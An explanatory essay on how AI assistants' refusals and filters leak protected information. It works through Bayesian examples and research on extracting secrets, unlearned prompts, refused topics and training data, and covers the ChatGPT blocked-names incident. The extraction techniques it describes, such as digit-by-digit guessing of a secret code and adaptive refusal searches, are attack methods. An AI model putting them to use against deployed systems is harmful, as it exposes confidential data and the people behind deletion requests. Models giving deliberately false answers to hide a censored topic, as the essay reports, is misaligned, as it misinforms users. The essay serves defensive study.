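# How an AI assistant's refusals reveal the information it withholds

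## What a refusal tells the person who asked

Developers train AI assistants to withhold dangerous instructions, and companies that deploy them often give them passwords, customer files or internal guidance to keep secret from users. Here, a refusal is any reply that withholds the requested content, whether the model declines, a filter blocks the output, or the system returns an error. The user can still see which questions the assistant refuses and which it answers, and that pattern can depend on the information the assistant is protecting.

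Suppose an assistant has a four-digit door code and an instruction not to reveal it. Someone asks whether the first digit is 0, then 1, then 2, and the assistant replies "no" each time. When they ask about 3, it replies "I can't discuss that", so they now know the first digit is 3. Each digit takes at most nine questions, since nine "no" replies leave only one possible value. The whole code therefore takes at most 36 questions, or about 22 on average if all digits are equally likely. The assistant never states the code, and a search of the transcript for the four-digit code would find nothing.

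An assistant leaks information about a secret when its behaviour, including a refusal, changes what an observer can reasonably believe about that secret, whether or not any of the secret text appears. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) argues for the same standard in AI safety testing, because someone can assemble forbidden knowledge from replies that are each harmless on their own.

### How the inference works

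Few assistants behave as regularly as the one with the door code. Most refuse some wrong guesses and answer some right ones, and Bayes' rule gives the amount that an observer can still learn. The prior is the probability the observer gives to a claim before seeing the reply, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. For a claim that is either true or false, the rule reads:

posterior after a refusal = (prior × refusal rate if true) ÷ (prior × refusal rate if true + (1 − prior) × refusal rate if false)

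Suppose the assistant refuses 90% of true claims about a digit and 10% of false ones. Out of 1,000 guesses at the digit, 100 are right and 900 are wrong, and the assistant refuses 90 of each. Half of the 180 refusals are therefore for right guesses, so a refusal raises the probability that a guess is right from 0.1 to 0.5.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a refusal is when the claim is true than when it is false, here 90% ÷ 10% = 9. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the posterior odds, so odds of 1 to 9 become 9 to 9, an even chance. A second refusal would multiply the odds by 9 again and raise the probability to 90% if it were independent of the first, but the same model's refusals to answer two wordings of one question usually aren't independent.

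| Refusal rate, true claims | Refusal rate, false claims | Likelihood ratio | Posterior after a refusal | Posterior after an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | unlimited | 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

All rows start from a prior of 0.1. In the last two, the rates are equal, so the ratio is 1 and the observer's probability stays at 0.1. This holds whether the assistant refuses nearly everything or only half.

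Consistent refusal means refusing with the same probability and in the same form whether the claim asked about is true or false. The form matters because an assistant could decline every guess but apologise only when the guess is right, and the apology would then confirm the guess. Testers estimate the refusal rates for true and false claims using matched pairs of questions, which are alike in wording and topic, with one containing a true claim and the other a false one.

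An answer can also leak information, as the last column of the table shows. If the assistant refuses 90% of correct guesses and 10% of incorrect ones, it lowers a guess's probability from 0.1 to about 0.01 just by answering. The posteriors after refusals and after answers, weighted by how often each occurs, average out to the prior, so whenever a refusal raises the probability of a claim, an answer must lower it.

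The content of an answer can also carry traces of a secret that the assistant correctly declines to state. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman (2026) gave five frontier models a secret word and asked each for a story. The word never appeared, but a second model trying to identify it from the story succeeded at rates that differed from chance, up to 79%. When told to actively hide the word, the models steered their stories away from it, and that avoidance was also detectable. Short jokes showed no leak. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) reports a case closer to the door code. Eight commercial models refused every direct request for a secret number, but a decoder trained on one model's ordinary replies recovered 82% of that model's four-digit secrets in full.

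### Four things a refusal can disclose

The door code is the simplest case, where the refusal reveals that the claim in the question is true. This can happen only if the system has information about whether the claim is true and its refusals depend on that information.

A refusal can also reveal that the system classified something as dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a request is blocked, developers who build on the company's models normally receive a label for the policy area that triggered the block, such as "cyber" or "bio". If the developer has switched on automatic retries and a second model answers, the response still records that the first model declined and in which category.

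Refusals that models write themselves tend to convey the judgement in prose. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and sorted the refusals by the reason given. About 70% cited harm or ethics, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the system's own rules and 1% cited a lack of ability. In 2% of all cases, a safety filter returned an error with no message from the model, which the researchers describe as in some ways a "maximally bare refusal". The prompts came from collections of harmful requests, so the shares may be quite different for questions about confidential files.

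When an assistant refuses to discuss confidential files, it is more likely to reveal that something exists than what it contains. Suppose a personnel assistant replies "no complaints on file" for most employees and "I can't discuss personnel matters" for one. The asker learns that there is probably a complaint about that employee, but nothing else about it. An assistant can reveal the existence of a confidential instruction or a deletion in the same way.

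Unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model stop giving particular information it learned earlier, also leaves detectable traces. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025) applied two unlearning methods to four open models and trained a classifier to tell the altered models from the originals. The classifier was over 90% accurate even on prompts unrelated to the deleted material. For one of the methods, it did substantially better with the models' internal activations than with their text alone, so the risk is greatest for models whose weights anyone can download. The classifier was also trained on labelled outputs from both versions, which an ordinary user would rarely have.

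A person who asks many questions can use the refusals to infer the developer's rule for what the assistant should refuse. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) describes an automated search that recovered 83% of the topics that Tulu-3, an open model, was trained to refuse.

Stopping one of these leaks may not stop the others, because each likelihood ratio applies to a particular claim. If the assistant with the door code refuses every question about digits, it is equally likely to refuse whether or not the first digit is 3, so the ratio for that claim falls to 1. Its refusals still suggest that it has a code, or at least an instruction about codes.

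### The system's judgement and the underlying fact

A refusal is direct evidence of the system's judgement but only indirect evidence of the underlying fact. The fact affects what information the system has, which affects its judgement, which in turn affects whether it refuses. An assistant with no access to a door code may refuse every question about it, but those refusals cannot vary with the digits, so they give no evidence of what the digits are.

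Unless the system flags requests perfectly, a refusal is weaker evidence that a request is dangerous than that the system flagged it. Suppose a system flags 80% of dangerous requests and 20% of harmless ones, then refuses 90% of flagged requests and 10% of the rest. A refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 9 for the claim that the system flagged the request. The system refuses 74% of dangerous requests and 26% of harmless ones, so the ratio for the claim that the request is dangerous is only about 2.8. A refusal should raise an observer's probability that the request is dangerous from, say, 0.1 to 0.24. As long as a fact about the request affects refusals only through the system's judgement, the ratio for the fact can't exceed the ratio for the judgement.

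Assistants sometimes refuse requests they could have answered without harm, and this over-refusal makes any refusal weaker evidence that the answer would have been harmful. Anthropic warns developers that benign security work can trigger its "cyber" category and beneficial life-science work its "bio" category. False positives are probably more common in "cyber". As of September 2026, Anthropic bills for refusals that arrive before any output only in categories where it measures few false positives, which include "bio" but not "cyber". A "bio" refusal may therefore deserve more weight than a "cyber" one, even if the two look alike to the asker.

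There is some evidence that a model's refusal can differ from its internal judgement of whether a request is harmful. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the internal states of three open models at the end of the user's text and at the end of the full input, after the formatting markers that close the user's turn. At the end of the user's text, the states grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. After the markers, they grouped by whether the model went on to refuse. Harmless prompts that the models wrongly refused were grouped with the other harmless prompts at the earlier position, so the models refused them without internally classing them as harmful. The models were small (7 to 8 billion parameters) and are now old, and it is uncertain how far the finding applies to current systems.

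### Where refusals come from

A refusal can reveal only the information used to produce it, and different refusal mechanisms use different information. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes three kinds of refusal: those triggered by classifiers that monitor a reply as it streams, error codes returned when an input fails validation, and refusals the model writes itself. These may look much the same to the user.

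Refusals written by the model come partly from training, in which developers reward it for declining certain requests. These refusals can depend on the question, the conversation so far and anything the model learned in training. If the model has learned whether a claim is true, its tendency to refuse may depend on the answer, even though nobody designed it to.

The deploying company's instructions also influence what an assistant refuses. OpenAI (2025) directs its models to follow the instructions of users and developers except in specific categories that require refusal or a safe partial answer. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a small set of hard rules that neither users nor developers can override, alongside a larger set of defaults. A refusal under a hard rule should look the same in every product built on the model, so it reveals little about any one company. When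 an assistant refuses a topic that the same model discusses elsewhere, the deploying company has probably told it to. The text containing that instruction often contains the secret too, as with the door code, and the model processes both when it replies.

Filters work outside the model, and an input filter checks the request before the model replies. If the filter uses only the question and the earlier replies, which the asker already knows, its refusal is answer-independent. An asker who could have predicted the refusal learns nothing from receiving it. Database researchers call this kind of refusal simulatable. The term comes from work on systems that answer statistical queries about confidential records and deny the queries that would expose someone. *Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) addresses the problem that the denials themselves can leak information.

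An output filter is a separate check that blocks text after the model has written it. Its refusals are answer-dependent, meaning the system decides whether to refuse by looking at the true answer or at the text the model was about to give. If the filter for the door code blocks any reply that confirms a digit, it will let every "no" through and stop every "yes", which reproduces the original leak exactly. If a filter acts during streaming, the point where the reply breaks off also shows roughly where the filter intervened.

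Finally, unlearning makes the model's behaviour depend on the material the developer removed, though the result may not read like a refusal. Chen and colleagues found that one altered model often produced incoherent text when asked about the removed subject but stayed coherent on other subjects. Incoherent text withholds the content as a refusal does, and it can indicate the limits of what was removed.

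Most deployed systems combine several of these mechanisms, so a refusal rate alone does not show which one caused the refusals. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports that Claude 4 Opus refused biology questions far more often than other models did, and attributes the difference to Anthropic's separate classifiers. Anyone who took those refusals as the model's own assessment of the questions would have mistaken their source.

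## Check whether the list of refused items is itself a secret

Someone setting or judging a refusal rule can start by listing everything the assistant will refuse and asking what a stranger would learn from the list. If a general chatbot declines to design weapons, the stranger would usually learn very little, because the developer's published policies already name the same categories. But if a hospital assistant declines questions about twelve named patients, the list would identify those patients and suggest that the hospital is protecting something about each of them.

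If a developer can't state a refusal rule without naming what it protects, refusals may reveal that information. A company could publish the rule "Refuse questions about complaints against staff" because it names nobody. But "Refuse questions about complaints against these ten people" contains ten names, and each refusal risks revealing one of them.

An asker can often reconstruct the list of refused items without seeing it. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, ten of them under investigation, and its personnel assistant refuses every question about those ten. It also mistakenly refuses 1% of questions about everyone else. Someone who asks one question about each employee will get about 30 refusals, ten of them for people under investigation. A refusal therefore raises the probability that an employee is under investigation from 0.5% to about 33%. If the mistaken refusals depend on the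 wording, asking a different question about the refused names would rule out most of the employees who aren't under investigation.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that the name "David Mayer" kept the chatbot from responding normally. According to a press report archived by the AI Incident Database, it would stop mid-answer, delete the text already on the screen and display "I'm unable to produce a response". 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* found that the names of two American law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect. Other users found three more names, Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza, bringing the total to six.

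Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributed the errors to a hard-coded output filter. The names caused no errors in OpenAI's API or on its testing site, both meant for developers, so outsiders could tell that the restriction was in the consumer app and not in the models' training.

Observers then tried to work out what the six people had in common, and Hood was the clearest lead. Fortune (2023) had reported that ChatGPT named Hood, an Australian mayor, among those found guilty in a bribery case. His lawyers said he had reported the bribes and was never charged. Hood threatened to sue, and Ars Technica reports that the dispute ended in April 2023, when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. Ars Technica's reporters first saw his name stop the chatbot a few months later. Turley had also written in April 2023 about a sexual harassment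 scandal that ChatGPT had invented about him. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* reports that Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had posted about using European privacy law to have ChatGPT's data on him deleted.

Guesses about why the other three names were blocked were poorly supported or wrong. Zittrain had made no complaint and did not know why his name was on the list, and nobody found a reason for Faber. Reddit users connected "David Mayer" with David Mayer de Rothschild, but Ars Technica found no evidence for this. Techdirt suggested a theatre historian who had once been confused with another man on terrorist watch lists. OpenAI told reporters that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged this name", which supports neither explanation. A complaint also did not guarantee a block. ChatGPT responded normally when Ars Technica tried the name of Mark Walters, who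 had sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023.

A block was therefore almost conclusive evidence that a name was on the list, but much weaker evidence of why it was there. Three of the six people had a known complaint or deletion request, which is a plausible reason for the block, but the evidence for that link is circumstantial. OpenAI says that at least one name was on the list by mistake. Techdirt criticised Ars Technica for claiming to know the reasons when it had mostly the same speculation as everyone else. The Ars Technica writer replied that the filter dated from the settlement with Hood and that OpenAI had not disputed his reporting. The settlement may explain why the filter exists, but not why each name is on it.

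OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might sometimes withhold information about people "to protect their privacy". It later acknowledged that the name "David Mayer" had been flagged by mistake, and by 3 December ChatGPT could write it again. In another report in the AI Incident Database, a spokesman declined to comment on individual cases. At that point, the other five names still stopped the chatbot.

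The block probably worked against Hood, because news articles explaining the error had to repeat the false accusation the filter was meant to suppress. The filter also disrupted requests involving other people with a listed name, such as a teacher's request to sort a class list that includes a David Mayer. Once the names were public, others could use them to disrupt the product. Ars Technica describes a demonstration in which a prompt engineer hid "David Mayer" in faint lettering in an image. The hidden name ended the chat, and a user might not have known why.

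### Topics a model is trained to refuse

Users found the ChatGPT names by chance and by trying other names, but a program can search for refusals systematically. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, the researchers supply the opening words of the model's reply, and the model continues with a list of topics it avoids. Their program then has the model write six requests about each new topic and counts the topic as refused if the model declines at least half of them. Each refused topic becomes a starting point for another round.

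To check how complete the results were, the researchers needed a model whose refused topics were already known. The developers of Tulu-3 had published its safety training data, which covers 36 topics. According to the paper's abstract, the search found 31 of them within 1,000 prompts, though the paper's breakdown by category adds up to 30. Asking Tulu-3 directly to list its forbidden topics produced 28, with fewer prompts. Both methods found every topic in the categories for harmful language, malicious uses, misinformation and privacy. The six topics that both missed were mostly odd ones, such as a user sharing a dream or asking the model for a personal recommendation.

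A company should assume that users can find out the main topics its assistant refuses to discuss, sometimes just by asking. This does no harm when the topics are fraud and malware, but it reveals a secret when the list includes a product the company has not announced or a lawsuit it hopes to settle quietly.

Direct questions worked less well on DeepSeek-R1-70B, a reasoning model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025. Repeatedly asking the model what it refused did not reveal the topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, but the automated search found refusals on Taiwan, Tibet, human rights, protests and censorship. A tester who relies on a model's own account of its refusals could miss the topics that matter most.

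The form of DeepSeek-R1's replies was also informative. The model normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but in a sample with equal numbers of refusals and answers, the reasoning was blank in 96% of the refusals. It was also blank before many short, harmless answers, so only 60% of the replies with blank reasoning were refusals. Blank reasoning was therefore weak evidence of a refusal, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. It also appeared before some longer answers that matched official Chinese positions. A reader who saw a long political answer without reasoning might suspect that training had shaped it, even though the model had not refused.

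Another American company, Perplexity, had retrained DeepSeek-R1 to remove its political restrictions and released the result as R1-1776. The full version refused none of the political topics the researchers examined. A compressed version, which stored each of the model's numbers in 8 bits to make it cheaper to run, refused ten groups of those topics. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's public API had been running the compressed version. Perplexity's own evaluation had used the full version, so it missed the refusals that customers encountered. The company had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

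Using the search as a test requires an API that lets the user begin the model's reply, and the researchers note that OpenAI, Gemini and Grok did not allow this. According to the project page for *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, the search finds only topics the model can put into words. The search also can't show whether the developer intended a refusal or the model generalised from something else in its training.

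### Political refusals in Chinese and other models

A list of refused topics can also reveal whose rules a model follows. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked nine models, four developed in China and five elsewhere, 145 questions about Chinese politics. They based the questions on events that Chinese authorities had censored on social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. For nearly every model, they asked each question in 100 separate conversations. They identified refusals by length and by stock phrases such as "I am unable", a method that agreed with human judgements over 90% of the time.

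When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five other models, from the Llama and GPT families, refused between 0% and 2.8%.

Chinese models might refuse more for reasons unrelated to censorship, such as weaker technology or different training text. Pan and Xu tested this with 30 less sensitive questions from the same set, on subjects that the government allows people to discuss. The gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models was much smaller on these questions. Pan and Xu also asked the questions in English, since training text shaped by Chinese censorship should affect replies in Chinese more. All the models refused more often in Chinese, but this difference was smaller than the one between Chinese and non-Chinese models.

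These checks make it hard to attribute the whole gap to technology or training text, but Pan and Xu stress that their study is observational and doesn't establish that regulation caused the refusals. ChatGLM, which refused least, was based on a version released before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. That fits a regulatory explanation, but ChatGLM was also developed at a university, which could explain the difference. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so the percentages may not describe current models.

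China's rules describe forbidden content only in broad terms, such as inciting subversion or harming the nation's image. A company has to decide which events and people those terms cover, and its model's refusals reveal some of those decisions. Refusals can also reveal how crudely the company applied those decisions. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

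Refusals could also help a user identify which company's model an app uses when the app's maker does not say. Suppose the app refuses one of the 145 questions in Chinese. On the study's averages, DeepSeek is about 13 times as likely to refuse as the non-Chinese model that refused most often (36% against 2.8%). The ratio would be different for newer versions, or if the maker added its own filter.

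Some of the models withheld information without appearing to refuse. One Chinese model, asked about Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, described him as a Japanese scientist. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models, although the Chinese models BaiChuan and ChatGLM were also within that range at about 8%. A false answer misinforms anyone who believes it and gives no sign that a rule applies, so a list compiled only from refusals will omit these topics.

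### Information a model has been made to forget

Whether the list of refused items is itself a secret matters most in unlearning, because people often ask for a deletion so that nobody will connect them with the deleted material. Chen and colleagues showed that outsiders can detect that a model has undergone unlearning. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) went further in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, identifying which questions the developer had removed.

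Their examples show why the question alone can be sensitive. A clinical assistant might refuse to discuss one patient in connection with HIV treatment, or a legal assistant might refuse only when a question pairs a company with the firm it secretly plans to buy. In both cases, the asker can infer the deleted fact from the combination that triggers the refusal.

The refusal is distinctive because these unlearning methods train the model to decline the deleted questions and answer everything else as before. Suppose a model can give the birthplaces of 200 authors, and its developer deletes the private details of one. If someone then asks about all 200, the model answers 199 times and declines once. Before the unlearning, nothing in its replies set that author apart.

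Au and colleagues assume an attacker who sees only the model's text and already has the retained prompts, which are questions the developer did not delete. The attacker's search combines names and question forms from those prompts. It keeps a running estimate of how suspicious each name is and asks more questions about names that keep drawing refusals. A question form counts for less if it draws refusals for nearly everyone. Once the search settles on a name, it tries that name in every question form and keeps the combinations the model refuses.

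The experiments covered three unlearning methods, three model families (Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters) and three standard test datasets. When the developer had deleted one item (a single name or a related pair of names), the search identified it in every case. The table gives the other results.

| Test data | Possible questions | Questions asked | Deleted prompts recovered | Share of recovered prompts that were correct | Deleted item found by random search |
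|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUSK | 1,278 | 500 | 86% | 68% | 85% |
| PISTOL | 18,216 | 1,000 | 95% | 66% | 30% |
| TOFU | 804,138 | 5,000 | 87% | 58% | 19% |

With the same number of questions, the random search did nearly as well as the adaptive search on the smallest set. The adaptive search made the greatest difference on TOFU, where a version that stopped as soon as one name stood out needed only 2,488 questions, about 0.3% of those possible. But between a third and two-fifths of the prompts it recovered were wrong, so an attacker would be much more confident about whose information the developer had deleted than about exactly what that information was.

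The usual test of unlearning would not have caught this, because it checks whether the model still gives the deleted answers, for instance by counting the words its replies share with them. On PISTOL, the unlearning method NPO reduced that overlap to zero, but the search still recovered 96% of the deleted prompts. A model could therefore pass the usual test and still reveal whose data its developer had removed.

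Refusing more widely did not hide the deletion either. On PISTOL, where the deleted items were relationships between pairs of names, the models also refused questions about neighbouring pairs. As a result, a search that tried every combination chose the wrong pair 11% of the time. The adaptive search tested the leading candidates again with more questions, compared their refusal rates, and chose the right pair every time.

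The unlearning method made some difference. LUNAR steers the model towards the internal states it has when it doesn't know something, so the model's refusals resemble ordinary ignorance. The search recovered 78% of the prompts deleted with LUNAR, compared with 94% for NPO and 97% for the third method, DPO. But LUNAR's refusals were also more precisely targeted, and 80% of the prompts the search returned were correct, compared with 53% for NPO and 59% for DPO. Making a deletion look like ignorance may therefore help somewhat, though it raises the question of whether "I don't know" is honest.

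Several features of the experiment favoured the attacker. The models were small, and much of the test data was synthetic, with regular question forms that are easy to recombine. The deleted names also appeared in the retained prompts, and an attacker without those prompts would have to guess both the names and the questions. A language model judged whether each recovered prompt matched a deleted one, and the two only had to share a topic to count as a match. When the developer had deleted two items instead of one, the search still ranked both above all others, but it got the number of deletions right in only 26 of 36 runs.

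Even so, a real attacker may not need all these advantages. A journalist who suspects that one of fifty politicians had something deleted already knows the candidate names and can write the questions. Au and colleagues suggest, but did not build, a defence that would make the model's replies about deleted material indistinguishable from its replies about comparable material it never had. They doubt that varying the wording of refusals would be enough, because their search recognises refusals by meaning as well as by set phrases and combines many replies. Until someone demonstrates such a defence, a developer that accepts deletion requests should treat the requesters' names as confidential too.

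### Filters that block memorised text

Some systems compare the model's output with its training data and block any passage that matches, so that the assistant doesn't reproduce copyrighted text or private records. The list of refused items is therefore the training data. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) showed that such a filter can reveal the data it was meant to protect.

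If an exact filter blocks every sufficiently long passage from the training data, then any such passage that the assistant does produce cannot have been in that data. Proving that a passage was in the data is harder, because the model might not have written it even without the filter. Where users can switch the filter off, they can compare the replies with and without it. Where they can't, an attacker can make the passage so predictable from the prompt that almost any capable model would complete it. If the assistant still doesn't, the filter is the likely reason. If the model alone would fail only 1% of the time, for example, the failure is 100 times as likely when the passage is in the training data as when it isn't (a likelihood ratio of 100).

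Debenedetti and colleagues tried this on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant with an optional filter that blocked matches with public code. They took changes made to a popular software project over several years and checked which ones Copilot would reproduce with the filter on. It reproduced all the changes made after October 2021, so they concluded that GitHub had last collected the training data around then. Copilot also reproduced some earlier changes, and the filter appeared to use approximate matching, so the result for any single change was less reliable than the overall date.

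In a second, simulated experiment, the researchers built a filter for GPT-Neo, a family of open models, and added 1,000 secret cryptographic keys to its list of blocked text. They then recovered about 90% of the keys in full, using roughly 340,000 queries for each. The models had never been trained on those keys, so the leak came entirely from the filter, and limiting what a model memorises during training would not have prevented it. The attack requires a very large number of queries and the opening text of each secret, which limits who could carry it out. However, key files all begin with the same standard line, so an attacker would already know the opening text of a key.

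The same reasoning applies to any filter whose list contains other people's information. Debenedetti and colleagues also examined a defence for image classifiers that rejects a query if it closely resembles one that any user has sent recently, so its list of refused items consists of users' queries. They submitted 2,000 images, half of which simulated users had already sent, and used the rejections to identify that half with no errors. A filter that checked each user's history separately would not have this problem, but it would miss an attacker who spreads queries over several accounts.

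In *Protection Is Not One Event*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) later tested a similar filter on documents that an assistant looks up while answering. The filter removed any run of eight words or word fragments that matched a protected source, which eliminated longer verbatim copying. But an attacker with three queries who could see the released text, the refusals and the gaps left by the filter still recovered 48% of the hidden facts from one model and 32% from another. On the first model, the attacker also identified the exact source document 42.5% of the time. The experiment doesn't show how much the attacker learned from the gaps and how much from the remaining text.

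### Documents the asker is not allowed to see

Companies often let an assistant search their internal documents to answer questions. Suppose an employee asks for the plan to close the Leeds office. If the assistant replies "You don't have permission to view that document", the employee learns that the plan exists, which may be the most sensitive thing about it. If the assistant says "not permitted" for restricted documents and "not found" for missing ones, anyone can check whether a rumoured document exists by asking for it.

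The assistant can avoid revealing whether the plan exists by giving the same reply in both cases. "I found nothing on this that you have access to" is true whether the plan is restricted or was never written. However, someone with a legitimate need for the document won't learn that there is something to request. For documents that everyone knows exist, such as payroll records, "not permitted" is more useful and reveals nothing new. The company can therefore sort its restricted documents by whether their existence is confidential, the same test that applies to any other list of refused items.

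The shared reply works only if the rest of the response doesn't depend on the hidden documents. This is difficult when the system searches everything before checking permissions. If it normally shows five results and removes two restricted ones, the employee sees three and may guess that something is missing. The restricted passages may also reach the model before the check. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Namboothiri (2026) in which systems of this kind exposed unauthorised material in 86% of ordinary queries.

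Checking permissions inside the database avoids both problems, because the search covers only what the employee may read. A restricted document then looks the same to the search as one that doesn't exist. Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), also covered by the survey, found that this approach reduced retrieval across customer accounts from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. Such results depend on accurate permission labels. Thornton (2026) found that some document-search defences remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the labels were wrong.

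Many companies don't have clean labels, so they use a filter that judges from a question's wording whether it concerns something confidential. Byun and colleagues (2025) found that such filters caught only 74% of the questions they should have when the questions didn't name the project. A filter that relies on project names needs a list of them, and that list is also secret. If the filter refuses questions about real confidential projects but questions about invented ones get a "not found" reply, an employee can find out whether a rumoured project name is real by asking about it.

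There is little direct evidence on how much people can learn from an assistant's refusals. Liu and colleagues reviewed 118 studies of defences for document-search systems, and only 11 allowed the attacker to adapt later questions to earlier replies. A test that asks each question once can show that the assistant withheld a document's contents, but not whether an employee could work out that the document exists by comparing several refusals.

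## Work out what refusals say about dangerous procedures

If a developer says its assistant won't help with weapons, the assistant still has to apply that policy to particular requests. Someone who sends it many similar requests can compare the ones it refuses with the ones it answers. If they couldn't tell which requests were dangerous themselves, the comparison will help them identify some of those that are.

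Suppose a technical field has 1,000 procedures with similar descriptions, and ten of them could cause serious harm. Someone who doesn't know which ten are dangerous asks an AI assistant for help with all 1,000. The assistant refuses 95% of the dangerous procedures, or 9.5 on average. It also mistakenly refuses 5% of the 990 harmless ones, or 49.5 on average. Dangerous procedures account for 9.5 of the 59 refusals, so a refusal raises the probability that a procedure is dangerous from 1% to about 16%.

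If the developer cuts mistaken refusals to 0.5% of harmless procedures and the assistant still refuses 95% of the dangerous ones, it refuses only about five harmless procedures. Dangerous procedures then account for 9.5 of roughly 14.5 refusals, so the probability that a refused procedure is dangerous rises to about 66%.

| Harmless procedures refused by mistake | Total refusals | Chance that a refused procedure is dangerous | Refused procedures per dangerous one |
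|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 207.5 | 5% | 22 |
| 5% | 59 | 16% | 6 |
| 0.5% | 14.5 | 66% | 1.5 |
| 0.05% | 10 | 95% | 1.05 |

The last column gives the number of refused procedures an asker would have to investigate for each dangerous one. Without the assistant, the asker would have to investigate 100 procedures for each dangerous one.

Developers have good reason to reduce mistaken refusals, because each one denies a legitimate user an answer. But the fewer mistaken refusals an assistant makes, the more strongly each remaining refusal indicates danger. Refusing fewer dangerous requests would do little to offset this. If the assistant with 0.5% mistaken refusals refused only half the dangerous procedures, a refused procedure would still have a 50% chance of being dangerous, and the assistant would be helping with the other five dangerous ones.

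The assistant's answers are informative too. At the 5% rate, it answers 941 requests, and on average only 0.5 of them involve a dangerous procedure, so the asker can rule out 94% of the procedures.

A specialist who could identify the dangerous procedures from their descriptions would learn little from the refusals. Refusals also save less work when dangerous procedures are common, because an asker could find one by picking at random. The risk is greatest when dangerous procedures are rare, look like harmless ones and are hard to identify without testing. Even then, a refusal can only single out a procedure the asker has already asked about, and it doesn't provide the details needed to carry it out.

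### Attention hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), defines an attention hazard as the risk created by drawing attention to especially potent ideas or data, even when these are already "known". He distinguishes this from a data hazard, where the specific details are dangerous, and an idea hazard, where the general idea creates a risk even without those details.

He argues that because there are countless ways to do harm, an adversary faces a "vast search task" in finding the one most likely to work, and anyone who points to the most effective ones makes the task easier. The assistant in the example does this when its refusals reduce 1,000 candidates to 59, or to about 14.

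Bostrom also argues that concealment can attract attention, because an adversary who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a book he calls rather dull, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. An assistant that openly refuses a request always reveals that it is withholding something, whereas censors can sometimes hide that they have removed anything.

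Bostrom catalogued possible harms and explicitly set aside how common or serious they are. He explains how a refusal could guide someone towards a dangerous procedure, but gives no evidence that this has happened.

### The Progressive case

In 1979, the US government tried to stop The Progressive, a political monthly in Wisconsin, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, and in doing so confirmed that much of the article was right. The magazine had commissioned it from Howard Morland, a freelance writer with little scientific training, who pieced together an account of how the bomb works from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons facilities.

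Four physicists reviewed a draft for the magazine and later wrote a book about the case, *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981). They recall finding serious technical errors in the draft as well as some plausible ideas. None of them had access to secret information about hydrogen bombs, and they agreed that they could not tell how closely Morland's diagrams matched real weapons.

In March 1979, the editors sent the final version of the article to the US Department of Energy and asked it to check its accuracy. The department instead objected to publication, saying the article contained secret data. The objection suggested that at least part of the article was right, but did not indicate which part.

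The government then had to show in court that publication would cause harm, which it could hardly do without vouching for the article's accuracy. According to DeVolpi and colleagues, its public affidavits presented Morland's account as an essentially correct, if incomplete, description of American weapons. They say nobody could have deduced this from public information. One affidavit excerpted in *The United States vs. The Progressive* calls the article more "comprehensive, accurate, and detailed" than anything previously published.

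The judge's ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), which temporarily barred the magazine from publishing the article, added to the confirmation. Judge Robert Warren cited the physicist Hans Bethe's statement that the manuscript described the essential design and operation of these weapons. Warren also found that it contained vital concepts not publicly available. He doubted that anyone could build a bomb from the article alone, since that would take a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he thought it might speed up a country's programme by providing "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". This is close to Bostrom's argument about search. By saying it publicly, Warren told anyone with a copy of the article that it was worth studying.

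The four physicists complained in a letter to Senator John Glenn that the government had released the information it was trying to protect. The department responded by classifying the letter. The Michigan Daily (1979) was one of several student newspapers that printed it anyway, under the heading *Letter questions gov't secrecy*. The physicists also warned that unauthorised copies of the article would now circulate with the government's endorsement. They suggested that officials might have deliberately confirmed the article's accuracy to make the information seem more sensitive and win a legal precedent.

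Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, had meanwhile used the department's objections as a test. He ran a contest to design a hydrogen bomb from public information, and he submitted the designs to the department for clearance. The first design that the department classified would win. The contest worked like the 1,000-procedures example, with a government office in place of the assistant.

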